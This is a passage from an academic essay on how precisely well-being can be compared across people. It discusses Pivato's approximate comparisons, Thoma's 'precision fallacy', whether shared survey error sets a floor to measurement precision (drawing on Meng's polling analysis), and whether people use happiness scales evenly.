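This makes it plausible that we can compare some minds, and suggests that comparisons get vaguer as minds grow less alike. Pivato gives a simple model of this in which everyone's scale has the same zero, but two people's units may differ by a factor of up to *c*^*d*, where *d* is the psychological distance between them and *c* is a constant greater than 1. The table applies the model, with *c* = 2, to the change that raises Ann's well-being by 3 and lowers Ben's by 2.

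| Distance between Ann and Ben | Weights admitted for Ben | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 to 1.41 | improvement |
| 1 | 0.5 to 2 | undecided |
| 3 | 0.125 to 8 | undecided |

At a distance of 3, Ann would have to gain more than 16 to make up for Ben's loss of 2. So the same policy could be a clear improvement if the two people were sisters, but undecided if they were strangers from very different cultures. Harsanyi also expected more errors about people from distant cultures, but on Pivato's model the vagueness could remain even if nobody made errors.

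The model is an illustration, and Pivato doesn't explain how to measure psychological distance. It is also unclear whether every kind of difference should count. Ann and Ben might disagree about religion, music and politics and still suffer about equally from a broken leg. Using a single distance makes comparing their pain as vague as comparing their pleasure in opera, which seems wrong.

It is surprisingly hard to build even a rough ranking of lives. An obvious rule is that anyone with more of every good thing is better off, whoever they are. Suppose the good things are health and company. A quiet life has 2 of health and 1 of company, a sociable life has 1 of health and 2 of company, and Ann prefers the quiet life while Ben prefers the sociable one. If we add a hundredth to both goods in either life, their preferences stay the same. But now:

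- Ann in the quiet life is better off than Ann in the improved sociable life, because she prefers it.
- Ann in the improved sociable life is better off than Ben in the ordinary sociable life, because she has more of both goods.
- Ben in the ordinary sociable life is better off than Ben in the improved quiet life, because he prefers it.
- Ben in the improved quiet life is better off than Ann in the ordinary quiet life, because he has more of both goods.

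These comparisons form a circle, as Olga's and Neil's did. Pivato credits the general result to Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, who showed that the rule fails whenever people's preferences differ even slightly. The circle depends on treating a difference of a hundredth as decisive between two people. If we required a large margin in both goods, a circle would arise only when tastes differed enough to outweigh the margin. The comparison between Zara and Juan would still hold, since hardly any difference in taste could make up for a concentration camp.

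Ranking lives requires comparing only levels of well-being, but adding up well-being across people requires units. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, therefore ranks gains directly. We can think of a set of different happiness meters, all consistent with what we know, without knowing which is correct. One person's gain is larger than another's if it is larger on every meter, and a policy is better if it has the higher total on every meter. Pivato proves that removing meters never reverses any of these rankings and may add new ones. Sen's range is the special case in which the meters differ only in the weight they give to Ben's units.

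### Fuzzy attitudes and the precision fallacy

Even one person's scale may be inexact. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) describes someone looking for a flat who cares about its size, the commute, the fixtures and closeness to nature. One day she chooses a small flat near work, and the next day a large one near the woods. On each day she would pay an extra euro to get her choice. Her choice changes because she has no settled view of how much commuting a bigger flat is worth, not because she has made a mistake about either flat.

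Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as errors. They try to work out which consistent preferences the person would have without the errors, and use those to measure her welfare. Thoma grants that a rational person would have complete and consistent preferences, but it doesn't follow that this person's welfare has an exact value now. The person ought to settle on some trade-off between size and commuting, but many trade-offs would be rational, and her present desires don't determine which one. The precision fallacy is to infer that an exact measure of people's welfare already exists from the fact that they ought to have exact preferences.

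The same thing can happen with lotteries, which complicates the usual way of constructing cardinal utility. People who choose inconsistently in Allais's case could become consistent by being more cautious in the second choice or bolder in the first, and each correction would give them a different utility scale. Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact determines which correction is truer to them.

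Her argument concerns one person's welfare, but fuzziness within people makes comparisons between them rough too, even with an exact rule for the exchange rate. In the earlier example, plan Y beat plan X by 1.05 to 0.85 under the zero-one rule, with X at 0.25 on Ben's scale. Suppose that Ben's attitudes settle only that X lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. The total for X then runs from 0.8 to 1.1, and the choice is undecided because the town's rule sets only the length of Ben's scale, not where X falls on it.

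Thoma's conclusion depends on measuring welfare by what people want. If well-being is a feeling, the flat-hunter might be definitely happier in one of the flats even though she doesn't prefer it. Some inconsistencies are mistakes, such as choosing a flat because of a false belief about the trains, but Thoma disputes the assumption that an exact preference must always lie beneath them.

Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) use people's incomplete preferences to derive an incomplete ranking of how well off they are. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, measured how complete such a ranking is in practice. They asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with a life of perfect health and perfect social relations on a lower income. For up to ten rounds, they lowered that income if the respondent preferred the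 alternative and raised it if she preferred her own life. The aim was to find her equivalent income, the income at which the healthy and sociable life would be exactly as good as her present one.

About 26% of respondents answered "Don't know" at some point, which ended the questions and left a range of possible equivalent incomes. They spent longer on that question than other people did, so they probably weren't clicking through without thinking. But even when Burone and Decancq ranked one person above another only if her whole range was above his, they could rank 88% of all pairs.

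That is encouraging for anyone who thinks rough comparisons are enough. However, the figure depends on the assumption that two people with the same equivalent income are equally well off, which is a moral choice much like the zero-one rule. It measures how many comparisons we lose because of fuzzy attitudes once we have made such a choice. It also covers only levels of well-being, so it doesn't show how often we could say whose gain is larger.

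### The edges of the range

One objection to a range from 0.5 to 2 is that its edges are too sharp. If we can't believe that Ben's unit is worth exactly 1.3 of Ann's, it is hard to believe that a weight of 2 is admissible and 2.01 isn't. Sen says that mathematics can articulate "the exact extent of inexactness", but someone who doubts that there is an exact rate will also doubt that the inexactness has an exact extent.

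Thoma's example of a tasteful flat shows why the edges are hard to place. Suppose a long row of flats runs from very tacky to very tasteful, each nearly identical to the next. Replacing one ornate golden door handle never seems to turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one, yet the flats at the two ends clearly differ. "Admissible weight for Ben" seems to be vague in the same way. Sen mentions "fuzzy" versions of partial comparability. One could, for example, give each weight a degree of admissibility, but would then have to explain why a weight of 2 is admissible to degree 0.4 and not 0.41.

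I think the complaint is right about the edges, but it does limited damage.

The change that gives Ann 5 and takes 2 from Ben is a loss overall only if Ben's weight exceeds 2.5, so it doesn't matter whether the range of possible weights ends at 1.9 or 2.2. The change that gives Ann 3 and takes 2 from Ben becomes a loss if his weight exceeds 1.5. If the upper limit of the range is vague, falling somewhere between 1.4 and 1.6, it is also vague whether this change is an improvement. Vague limits therefore affect only the verdicts that turn on weights near those limits. But a planner who announces a range of 0.5 to 1.4 has in effect decided that the second change is an improvement. It would be more candid to announce the threshold of 1.5 and argue about whether Ben's weight could be that high.

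### Choices that the ranking leaves open

A town choosing between policies A and B gets no answer if Ben's weight can be anything from 0.5 to 2. Sen replies that quite limited comparability is often enough for a decision. Pivato lists cases such as taking money from the extremely rich to give to the very poor, or quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. These cases are fairly easy, and few people needed a theory to decide them. Many political disputes are about smaller differences, where an incomplete ranking is more likely to leave the choice open.

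Rough comparisons can still narrow the options. Suppose the town could also choose policy C, which gives Ann 1 and Ben 0.5. Policy A gives Ann 3 and Ben nothing, so it beats C by at least 1 at every weight in the range, and the town can discard C. The town could not have excluded C using the Pareto order, because Ben prefers C to A. It then has to choose between A and B on other grounds, such as whose turn it is to benefit, or by a vote. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) defend incomplete rankings for a similar reason in climate policy and pandemics, where people disagree about how much inequality matters but may still agree about some of the options.

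Some tasks, such as identifying the worst-off tenth of a population so that a government can help them, require a complete ranking. Burone and Decancq prove that, under four conditions, the only way to turn each person's range into a single number is to take a weighted average of its two ends, but the conditions don't determine the weight. A cautious government might put all the weight on the lower end, to help everyone who might be badly off. In the Dutch survey, 65% of the worst-off tenth on that measure had answered "Don't know", and the group's average income was about €1,600 a month. With all the weight on the upper end, 20% had answered "Don't know", and the average income was about €1,075. Fewer than half of the people in one group were also in the other. Making a complete ranking therefore requires deciding whether to give priority to people who may be badly off or to people who certainly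 are.

### A chain of undecided steps

Incomplete rankings also allow a series of individually acceptable choices to leave one person worse off and nobody better off. Suppose a town makes the undecided change in which Ann gains 3 units and Ben loses 2. Later it makes another in which Ann loses 3.5 and Ben gains 2. The total for that change ranges from −2.5 to 0.5, so it is undecided too. Ben is now back where he started, and Ann is half a unit worse off. If the town makes both changes ten times, Ann loses 5 units and Ben gains nothing.

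The town could avoid this by choosing one weight for Ben and keeping to it. At any single weight, the totals of the two steps add up to −0.5, so at least one step is a loss. At 1.2, for example, the first step is worth 0.6 and the second −1.1, so the town would stop after the first. The town could also keep the range of weights and refuse any step that leads to a position worse than one it has already given up. Whether the second step was acceptable would then depend on the town's history as well as on the step's effects on Ann and Ben.

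Thoma's argument explains why such chains don't show that there must be an exact rate, although some people take them to. Her flat-hunter would lose money if she paid an estate agent a fee every time she changed her mind, so she has a good reason to settle on one trade-off. She can choose it arbitrarily, and her desires stay as vague as before. In the same way, the town has a reason to adopt 1.2 and apply it consistently, but it would have had the same reason to adopt 1.3.

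### A vague rate and an unknown one

A range of 0.5 to 2 could mean that Ben's unit has an exact value somewhere in the range and we don't know it, or that it has no exact value. Pivato explains the difference with an example from physics. In classical physics, one of two distant events may have happened before the other even if our clocks are too imprecise for us to know which. In special relativity, if the events are so far apart that light could not travel from either to the other in time, neither of them happened first. With a better clock, we could find the order of the events in the classical case, but not in the relativistic case, because they have no order.

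What a planner can reasonably do depends on whether the exact rate is unknown or doesn't exist. *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* has one model for incomplete comparisons and another for complete comparisons that the planner doesn't know. If the rate exists but is unknown, she can assign probabilities to its possible values. Suppose she thinks every weight for Ben from 0.5 to 2 is equally likely. The average is 1.25, so the change that gives Ann 3 and costs Ben 2 has an expected total of 0.5, and she has a reason to make it. If there is no exact rate, there is no true value for the probabilities to describe, and using the average is just another way to pick a weight.

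Averaging is awkward even for an unknown rate, because the result can depend on whose unit we hold fixed. Suppose a change gives Ann 2.3 of her units and takes 2 of his from Ben. If we count in Ann's units, one of Ben's is worth 1.25 of hers on average, so the expected total is 2.3 − 2 × 1.25 = −0.2. If we count in Ben's units with the same probabilities, one of Ann's is worth about 0.92 of his on average, and the expected total is about +0.13. The planner would have to justify her choice of unit before using the average.

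Large numbers of people also help when the weights are unknown, but not necessarily when they are indeterminate. Suppose a policy gives 3 units each to 1,000 people and takes 1 unit each from another 1,000, and everyone's weight lies between 0.5 and 2. If the weights are unknown and vary independently from person to person, they will nearly average out across each group, as Edgeworth hoped, and the policy is almost certainly an improvement. If the weights are indeterminate and we admit every combination, one combination gives all the winners 0.5 and all the losers 2. The total is then 1,500 − 2,000 = −500. Other combinations give a positive total, so whether the policy is an improvement is undecided however many people it affects. A defender of rough comparisons could reasonably refuse to admit such a lopsided combination, but she would need a reason other than its improbability.

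The Dutch survey seems to show both kinds of limit. As long as people could answer, each question halved the remaining range, and after ten rounds the median range was only €2 wide. Most of the wide ranges belonged to people who had answered "Don't know", and some were more than €2,300 wide. But the survey stopped questioning people once they gave that answer, so it could not have narrowed their ranges further. Burone and Decancq leave open whether these people had no preference or just found the question difficult.

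Asking people again might not settle whether their earlier imprecision was a mistake. Someone who could give only a range in February might give an exact answer in March, either because she has worked out what she wanted all along or because she has now made up her mind. In the second case, the new answer doesn't show that her February range was an error.

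## The view that measurement error sets a floor to precision

It may be pointless to measure well-being more finely than our methods allow, even if there is an exact exchange rate between Ann's units and Ben's. If a method's errors are larger than the difference between two policies, extra decimal places won't show which policy is better. People often say this in passing, but nobody seems to have set out the argument in full, so the steps below are a reconstruction.

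1. Any method of estimating how much better one option is than another has some shared error, which pushes many people's measurements in the same direction.
2. More data of the same kind reduces the random error but not the shared error.
3. If the true difference between two options is much smaller than the shared error, the method's verdict is little more reliable than a coin toss, however much data we have.
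4. A verdict like that is no reason to choose one option over the other.
5. So there is a size of difference below which the method gives us no reason to choose, and any further precision is illusory.

The argument is strongest as a claim about what surveys can detect. Its defender can accept that small differences matter, since a hundredth of a point for each of a million people adds up to 10,000 points of well-being, and still doubt that surveys could show whether a policy had produced such a difference. The fourth step is the weakest, because a verdict only slightly more likely than chance to be right is still some evidence.

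### Effects on one person and effects on average

Suppose a town wants to know how much a course of therapy raises people's well-being on a scale from 0 to 10. Ann takes the course and reports a 7. To find her gain, the town would have to know what she would have reported then without the course, which nobody can observe. Her answer from before the course is a poor substitute, since she may have changed jobs or recovered on her own in the meantime.

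Researchers get round this by choosing at random who takes the course. The two groups are then alike on average, so the difference between their average reports is an estimate of the average effect, but it doesn't show who gained. Suppose that without the course half the population would report 5, like Ann, and the other half would report 7, like Ben. If the course adds 1 to everybody's report, the people who take it will report 6 and 8. If it adds 3 for people like Ann and takes 1 from people like Ben, they will report 8 and 6. Either way, half the group reports 6, half reports 8, and the average gain is 1. A trial of any size would give the same result in both cases, unless the researchers could tell the two types apart beforehand.

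We could test some treatments repeatedly on one person, if their effects wear off quickly. Suppose a sleeping pill adds 0.1 to Ann's daily report, which otherwise varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1. By the usual statistical standards, she would need about 1,600 days with the pill and 1,600 without it, which would take more than eight years. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) calls prediction for individuals the harder problem and deals only with averages.

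A utilitarian often needs only the average, because multiplying it by the number of people gives the total. But this works only if everyone's points are worth the same. If one of Ben's points is worth two of Ann's, the course is worth an average of 1.5 of Ann's points when everyone gains 1, but only 0.5 when Ann gains 3 and Ben loses 1. The average change is 1 point in both cases, so we can't tell from the trial which happened. When the exchange rate is unknown, it therefore matters again who gained.

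### How many people it takes

The number of people a trial needs depends on how much their answers vary. Assume a standard deviation of 2 points on the 0–10 scale. By convention, researchers use a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of people needed in each group to detect an average effect of size *d* is then

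*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / *d*², or about 63/*d*².

Detecting an effect of 0.1 points takes about 6,300 people per group, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 630,000. The second trial would be extremely expensive, but nothing else prevents it. Random error doesn't set a floor on its own, because a large enough sample can reduce it as far as we like.

Shared error does set one. If *s* is the standard deviation of individual answers, *N* is the number of people and *t* is the typical size of the shared error, then the typical error of an average is

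√(*s*²/*N* + *t*²).

With *s* = 2 and *t* = 0.05, the error is 0.206 for 100 people, 0.054 for 10,000 and 0.050 for a million. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to a million reduces the error by only about 0.004. At any size, this survey is less accurate than a survey of 1,600 people (*s*²/*t*²) with no shared error.

A small shared error becomes large when we add up well-being over a population. In a total for a million people, random errors partly cancel and come to about 2,000 points, while the shared error adds up to 50,000.

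The next table shows the effect on trials if a shared error of 0.05 remains in the difference between the two groups and the researchers allow for it in their test.

| True average effect | People per group, no shared error | People per group, shared error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 700 | 890 |
| 0.2 | 1,600 | 3,100 |
| 0.15 | 2,800 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 6,300 | no number is enough |
| 0.01 | 630,000 | no number is enough |

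The shared error hardly matters for an effect of 0.3 points, but a trial of a 0.15-point effect must be about eight times as large as it would be without that error. No trial of this kind can meet the usual standard for an effect smaller than 2.8 times the shared error, or 0.14 points.

### Large samples with a small bias

These figures assume a value for *t*, but election polls let us see how large a shared error can be, because the votes are eventually counted. Meng proves that the gap between a sample's average and the population's is always exactly

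*ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that responded, *σ* is the standard deviation of the quantity we are measuring, and *ρ* is the correlation between that quantity and whether a person responded. When pollsters pick people at random and everybody they pick responds, *ρ* is zero on average. For people who said they would vote for Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential election, Meng found a *ρ* of about −0.005, which means Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to respond.

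Suppose that 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, answer a poll with this correlation, and that half of all voters support Trump. The formula implies that about 0.95% of his supporters answered, against 1.05% of everyone else. The poll would put his support at 47.5%, which is 2.5 points too low. The usual calculation, which considers only random error, would give a standard error of about 0.03 points, so the actual error is about 76 times that standard error. A random sample of about 400 voters would have been just as accurate. Collecting ten times as many answers would not change the 47.5% estimate if the two response rates stayed in the same ratio.

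Meng also considers a correlation of 0.05, which many researchers would think very small. With that correlation, a survey answered by half the eligible voters in the United States, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

The problem returned in 2024. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) examined a survey of 60,000 American adults whose organisers had matched the sample to the population on traits such as gender and race. Before weighting, the survey's estimate of Trump's share of the vote was about as accurate in each state as a random sample of between 12 and 22 people. The equivalent random sample was 19 people for the 4,222 respondents in Texas and 17 for the 88 in Wyoming, so surveying nearly fifty times as many people in Texas added almost no accuracy.

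If unhappy people were as reluctant to answer a well-being survey as Trump's supporters were to answer polls in 2016, a survey of 1% of the population would overstate average well-being by about 0.1 points (again assuming a standard deviation of 2). Meng's formula also covers only the error that comes from who answers. It assumes that the answers are accurate, which is much easier to believe of votes than of well-being ratings.

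### Errors that average out

The usual reply to worries about measurement is that errors cancel in a large population. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, proves a version of this that covers exchange rates as well as utilities. His planner observes each person's utility with random error and doesn't know anybody's exchange rate. She adds up the observed utilities without correcting for either problem and picks the option with the highest total.

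In one of Pivato's examples, utilities range from −9 to 9, the errors in them have a variance of 5, and people's exchange rates average 1 with a variance of 1. That is a lot of ignorance, since the typical error in an exchange rate is as large as the rate itself. Yet with 600,000 people, there is a 99% chance that the chosen option's average utility is within 0.2 of the best possible. (His proof bounds the error for any one option. A planner who picks the highest of a great many estimates will tend to pick one with lucky errors, so she may need more people.)

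This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we can't estimate a city's total without knowing Ann's exchange rate. But the proof assumes that people's errors are independent and average zero, which rules out shared error. Suppose a policy gives 3 points to each person in one half of a city and takes 2 from each person in the other half. Pivato's method gives an average gain of 0.5. If the losers all belong to a group whose points are each worth 1.6 of the winners', the true average is (3 − 3.2)/2 = −0.1, and the policy does harm. In a city ten times the size, the harm per person would be the same, but the planner would be even more confident that the policy did good.

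Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, makes the same distinction about surveys. Random differences in how people use a scale average out, but if Finns as a group use it differently from other people, surveying more Finns won't correct the average. We need evidence about scale use to tell how much groups differ in this way.

### Errors that cancel, and errors we can correct

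Even a large error doesn't affect a comparison if it is the same for both options, as with the slipped thermometer used in both houses. A trial can still measure an effect correctly if reluctance among unhappy people raises the average by 0.1 in both groups. *Big data, big problems* (2021) defends large surveys of Covid vaccination on similar grounds, after critics had used Meng's measure to argue that bias had removed nearly all the information in them. It argues that Meng's measure doesn't help us judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. A survey that overstates vaccination by the same amount every week can still show how fast vaccination is rising.

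These errors often cancel only partly. If the shared error in each group's average is typically 0.05 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the averages has a typical error of about 0.02. If the errors are uncorrelated, it is about 0.07, which is larger than the error in either average. The floor therefore depends on the comparison, and the same survey can have a low floor for comparing this year with last year and a high one for comparing two countries.

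Randomisation helps a lot, but it can't guarantee that the errors are equal across groups. A course of therapy may change how people talk about their feelings as well as how they feel. People who found it useless may stop answering the questionnaires, or grateful ones may exaggerate. Each of these errors would affect only the group that took the course.

An error in the unit doesn't cancel either. In the choice between policies A and B, Ann gains 3 of her units under A and Ben gains 2 of his under B. Suppose the best estimate is that one of Ben's units is worth 1.4 of Ann's, with a typical error of 0.2. Policy A is then ahead by 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 of Ann's units, but the typical error in that lead is 0.4. Trials with thousands of people like each of them could measure the two gains as exactly as we like, but the error in the exchange rate between their units would remain. The noise-floor argument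 is most troubling for comparisons between people here, because the hardest policies to choose between often help different people.

If we know the size and direction of an error, we can subtract it. Plant points out that distorted scales are no obstacle in principle if we know the distortion. Chooi tried this with the 2024 survey by assuming that Trump's supporters would be as reluctant to respond as they had been in 2016. This reduced the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 percentage points to 5. Chooi adds that the correction worked because the bias was similar in both elections, and that the bias may be different next time.

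Reducing shared error can improve an estimate far more than enlarging the sample. If calibration lowered *t* from 0.05 to 0.02, a very large survey would be as good as a random sample of 10,000 people instead of 1,600. Meng calculates that cutting *ρ* by even a fifth increases the effective sample size by more than half.

Meng explains that nobody can estimate *ρ* from the sample alone, since it contains only people who answered. Pollsters learn their error when officials count the votes, but well-being researchers have no such count. They can compare answers from people who were easy to reach and people who were hard to reach, or compare one kind of question with another, but each check has errors too. A census in which everybody took part would at least reveal bias in who answers, but it isn't clear what would reveal an error in the exchange rate.

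### What a floor would and would not show

So far, the floor applies to a particular method, such as a survey with a given shared error. Researchers need a different method to lower it, and the argument gives them a reason to look for one. Today's surveys don't show that nobody will ever detect an effect of 0.1.

When a quantity is loosely defined, as the temperature of a room is, the loose definition limits how precisely any instrument can measure it. JCGM's dictionary calls this definitional uncertainty and describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of a given quantity. "Ann's happiness in March" might mean her average over every waking hour, or only over the days she was well enough to go to work. If those averages are 6.4 and 6.6, no instrument can give a single figure until we choose between the two meanings.

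A limit on knowing the exchange rate might be harder to remove. List's imaginary brain scanner could compare Ann's gain with Ben's only if we assumed that their brains work alike. If every possible instrument needs a similar assumption, and nothing could test it, then part of the error would remain whatever instrument we used. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how minds relate to evidence, and survey statistics provide no support for it.

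List's warning about ignorance and indeterminacy implies that even a permanent floor to the precision of measurement would not show that there are no exact facts about well-being below that floor. Showing this requires a further premise about well-being, such as Bergström's about unnoticed changes or Hausman's about preferences. Anyone who accepts either premise already has a reason to doubt very fine comparisons, and the size of the error in our surveys does not strengthen that reason.

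### When noise dominates

Nobody has clearly defined when noise "dominates" a calculation. This is a fair objection to turning the argument into a rule that we should ignore any consideration once noise dominates. If a planner can decide case by case when a difference is too small to distinguish from the noise, she can dismiss whatever she would rather not count.

We can use the formula for the error of an average to define when noise dominates. Let *d* be the difference we want to detect, and *e* the typical error in our estimate of it, which is √(*s*²/*N* + *t*²) for an average or the equivalent for a comparison. Noise dominates when *e* is larger than *d*. If this is only because *N* is small, more data will help. If *t* alone is larger than *d*, more data won't help, and the difference is below the method's floor. To apply this definition, a planner has to state her estimates of *s*,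 *t* and *N*, which other people can then dispute. Estimating *t* is the hard part, because it can't be calculated from the data.

If the shared error follows a bell curve centred on zero and the sample is very large, the chance that the method picks the better option depends on the ratio of *d* to *t*, and nothing special happens where the two are equal.

| True difference as a multiple of *t* | Chance of picking the better option |
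|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 98% |

So the floor is gradual, much like the thresholds in perception experiments, and its position depends on the standard chosen. Requiring 98% reliability puts it at twice *t*, and the usual standard for trials puts it at 2.8 times *t*.

This also shows what is wrong with the fourth step of the argument. A method that picks the better option 54% of the time is a poor guide, but if two policies cost the same and we know nothing else about them, it is still sensible to choose the one with the higher estimate. The estimate should simply carry little weight. Suppose that, before the trial, we expected the difference between two such policies to be around zero, with a typical size of 0.05, and that the typical error of the trial is also 0.05. An estimated advantage of 0.04 then becomes a best guess of 0.02. That is small enough for a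 modest difference in cost or fairness to outweigh it, but it isn't zero. (Whether to pay for a better estimate is a separate question, and so is the effect of consequences nobody has thought of.)

Treating small differences as zero can also cause a substantial loss when there are many of them. Suppose a government considers twenty policies, each of which would raise average well-being by 0.05 points, and each evaluation has an error of 0.05 that all its respondents share. A trial could detect only effects of at least 0.14, so a government that ignored undetectable effects would reject all twenty policies and miss out on a total gain of 1 point. If the evaluations used different methods with unrelated errors, the errors would partly cancel. The typical error in the total would be only about 0.22, and the total gain would be easy to detect. If the evaluations all used the same questionnaire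 with the same bias, the errors would add up to about 1 point, as large as the gain.

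## Whether people use well-being scales in the same way

Much of the shared error in a well-being survey could come from how people turn their feelings into numbers. Suppose that policy A takes Ann from 6 to 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, while policy B takes Ben from 2 to 4. Ann gains three points and Ben gains two, so A seems better. This assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so that going from 2 to 3 is as large a change as going from 7 to 8. It also assumes that a number means the same thing whoever gives it and whenever they give it. Plant calls these conditions linearity and comparability, and likens a scale to a measuring stick that may be bent, or longer for some people than for others.

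Using the same scale and having equally spaced points on it are separate conditions, and either can fail without the other. If everyone uses the same scale but its points are unequally spaced, two people who both answer 7 are equally happy, but Ann's rise of three points could still be a smaller gain in happiness than Ben's rise of two. If each person's points are equally spaced but a point represents a different amount of happiness for Ann than for Ben, we can compare Ann's gains with each other but not with Ben's.

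### Relabelling ordered answers

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that surveys can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average, even if everyone uses the answers in the same way. Many surveys offer only the answers "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Researchers must assign numbers to these answers, and any other numbers in the same order would fit equally well.

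An earlier draft, Bond and Lang's *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2016), contains this example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier. We can calculate averages by setting the border between the two lower answers at 0 and the border between the two upper ones at 1, and assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. The average is then 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B. But happiness also varies more in B, with a standard deviation of 0.68 against 0.59 in A, and the least happy 13% of B are less happy than the least happy 13% of A.

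Now suppose that we stretch the lower part of the scale by replacing each level of happiness *x* with −e^(−*cx*), where *c* is a positive number. Everybody stays in the same order, but differences among unhappy people count for more. If *μ* is a group's original average and *σ* its standard deviation, the new average is

−exp(−*cμ* + ½*c*²*σ*²),

so a wide spread now counts against a group. When *c* is above about 1.75, A comes out happier. (At that value, a small change at the lower border counts nearly six times as much as one at the upper border.) Some value of *c* will reverse the ranking whenever the two spreads differ, although in some cases we have to stretch the top of the scale instead of the bottom. Two estimated spreads are almost never exactly equal.

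In an empirical appendix with the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) reworked nine well-known findings and reversed each one. The table shows how much they had to stretch the scale to reverse five comparisons. One of these comparisons comes from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that gave poor families vouchers to move to better-off areas.

| Finding under a bell curve | Stretching that reverses it |
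|---|---|
| Married men are happier than men who never married | The top, with less skew than US incomes |
| Families offered vouchers to move are happier | The top, with less skew than US incomes |
| Married people living with children are less happy than those without | The bottom, with about as much skew as US wealth |
| People are less happy in years when they are disabled | The top, with far more skew than US wealth |
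| Married women are happier than women who never married | The bottom, to an extreme degree |

Country rankings also changed a great deal. Nigeria ranked first among 59 countries when Bond and Lang stretched the top of the scale until happiness was as skewed as American wealth, and last when they stretched the bottom by the same amount. Iraq stayed in the bottom ten throughout.

Bond and Lang call all of these relabellings equally defensible from the data. They are right if we consider only the survey answers, but we may have other reasons to find some relabellings more plausible than others. To conclude that disability makes people happier, we would have to believe that a few disabled people are so happy that they outweigh everybody else. Bond and Lang themselves find it easy to believe that disabled people are less happy on a broad range of scales.

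### Reasons to use a scale evenly

Plant replies that this argument only shows what would follow if people used scales very unevenly, without evidence that they do. He thinks people have a good reason to space the points evenly. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Somebody who wants her survey answer to be understood must similarly guess how other people will read her number. Even spacing is the obvious guess, since rulers and weighing scales work that way. If she spaced the points unevenly, nobody could know which of the countless possible spacings she had chosen. Plant suggests that the obvious endpoints are the most and the least happiness that people realistically experience, so that 7 means 70% of the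 way up.

Some evidence fits the view that people treat the steps on a scale as roughly equal. The economist Andrew Oswald asked people to mark their height on a line from "very short" to "very tall". Their marks had a correlation of 0.8 with their measured heights and rose with them in nearly a straight line. In another experiment, people who placed labels from "very bad" to "very good" on a scale from 1 to 1,000 spaced them roughly equally. When researchers asked people about their mood twice, a week apart, the two answers differed by about as much for cheerful people as for gloomy ones. If each point stood for ten times as much happiness as the one below, we would expect answers near the top to differ far less. But this inference assumes that cheerful people's moods vary as much as other people's.

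The argument from communication supports equal steps better than it supports shared endpoints. As Plant admits, a Dutchman and an Albanian may mean different heights by "very tall", because each compares himself with the people around him. Plant expects less difference with happiness, since people everywhere share a biology and see others fall in love or lose a child. That is plausible for feelings, but less so for life satisfaction, which people may judge by what they think is possible for someone like them. If each person takes the ends of the scale to be the limits of her own possible happiness, then adding up everyone's scores is a version of the zero-one rule and has the same drawbacks.

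Plant also argues that nobody treats the numbers as mere rankings, since we would all expect a person who answers 9 to be happier than one who answers 2. But Bond and Lang can accept this and still deny that we know which of two groups has the higher average. To settle the dispute, we need to know how uneven people's scales are. Plant concluded in 2024 that plausible departures from even spacing would change few practical conclusions, if any, but there was little direct evidence at the time.

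### Measuring the unevenness

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, use a number *C* to measure how unevenly spaced the points on a well-being scale are. *C* is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring points, divided by the largest value that standard deviation could have. It is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if one gap takes up the whole scale, leaving the others at zero.

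In April 2026 Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10. The respondents then saw a line with a slider for each number and moved the sliders until the distances matched what they had meant by the numbers. The sliders began in random positions, so nobody could produce an even scale by leaving them alone. Average *C* was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on how the researchers screened and adjusted the answers. About 36% of the respondents who passed the checks said they had wanted perfectly equal steps, roughly another third had a *C* below 0.2, and very few were above 0.5.

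People may not know how they use a scale, so it helps that other methods gave similar results. In one, researchers told a random half of respondents to treat the scale as evenly spaced, and comparing their answers with the other half's gave 0.12. Comparing people's ratings of their own height with their actual height gave 0.14, and doing the same for weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another.

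Kaiser and Lepinteur call these departures mild, but a *C* of 0.2 can have a large effect. On a scale from 0 to 10, *C* is exactly 0.2 if each of the five lower steps is four times as large as each of the five upper ones. Ann's move from 6 to 9 then covers 12% of the scale and Ben's move from 2 to 4 covers 32%, so policy B is much better. If the upper steps are the large ones, the figures are 48% and 8%, and policy A is much better. With unevenness at the top of the plausible range, a point near the bottom of the scale can therefore be worth anywhere from a quarter as much as a point near the top to four times as much, rather than the same amount.

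This may be too pessimistic about populations. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that which steps on the scale were too large or too small varied from person to person, with no common pattern. Such distortions partly cancel in an average, so the average scale could be more even than most people's own. The two survey methods that compared whole groups still showed some unevenness, though chance differences between small groups can inflate those figures.

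### Signs and trade-offs

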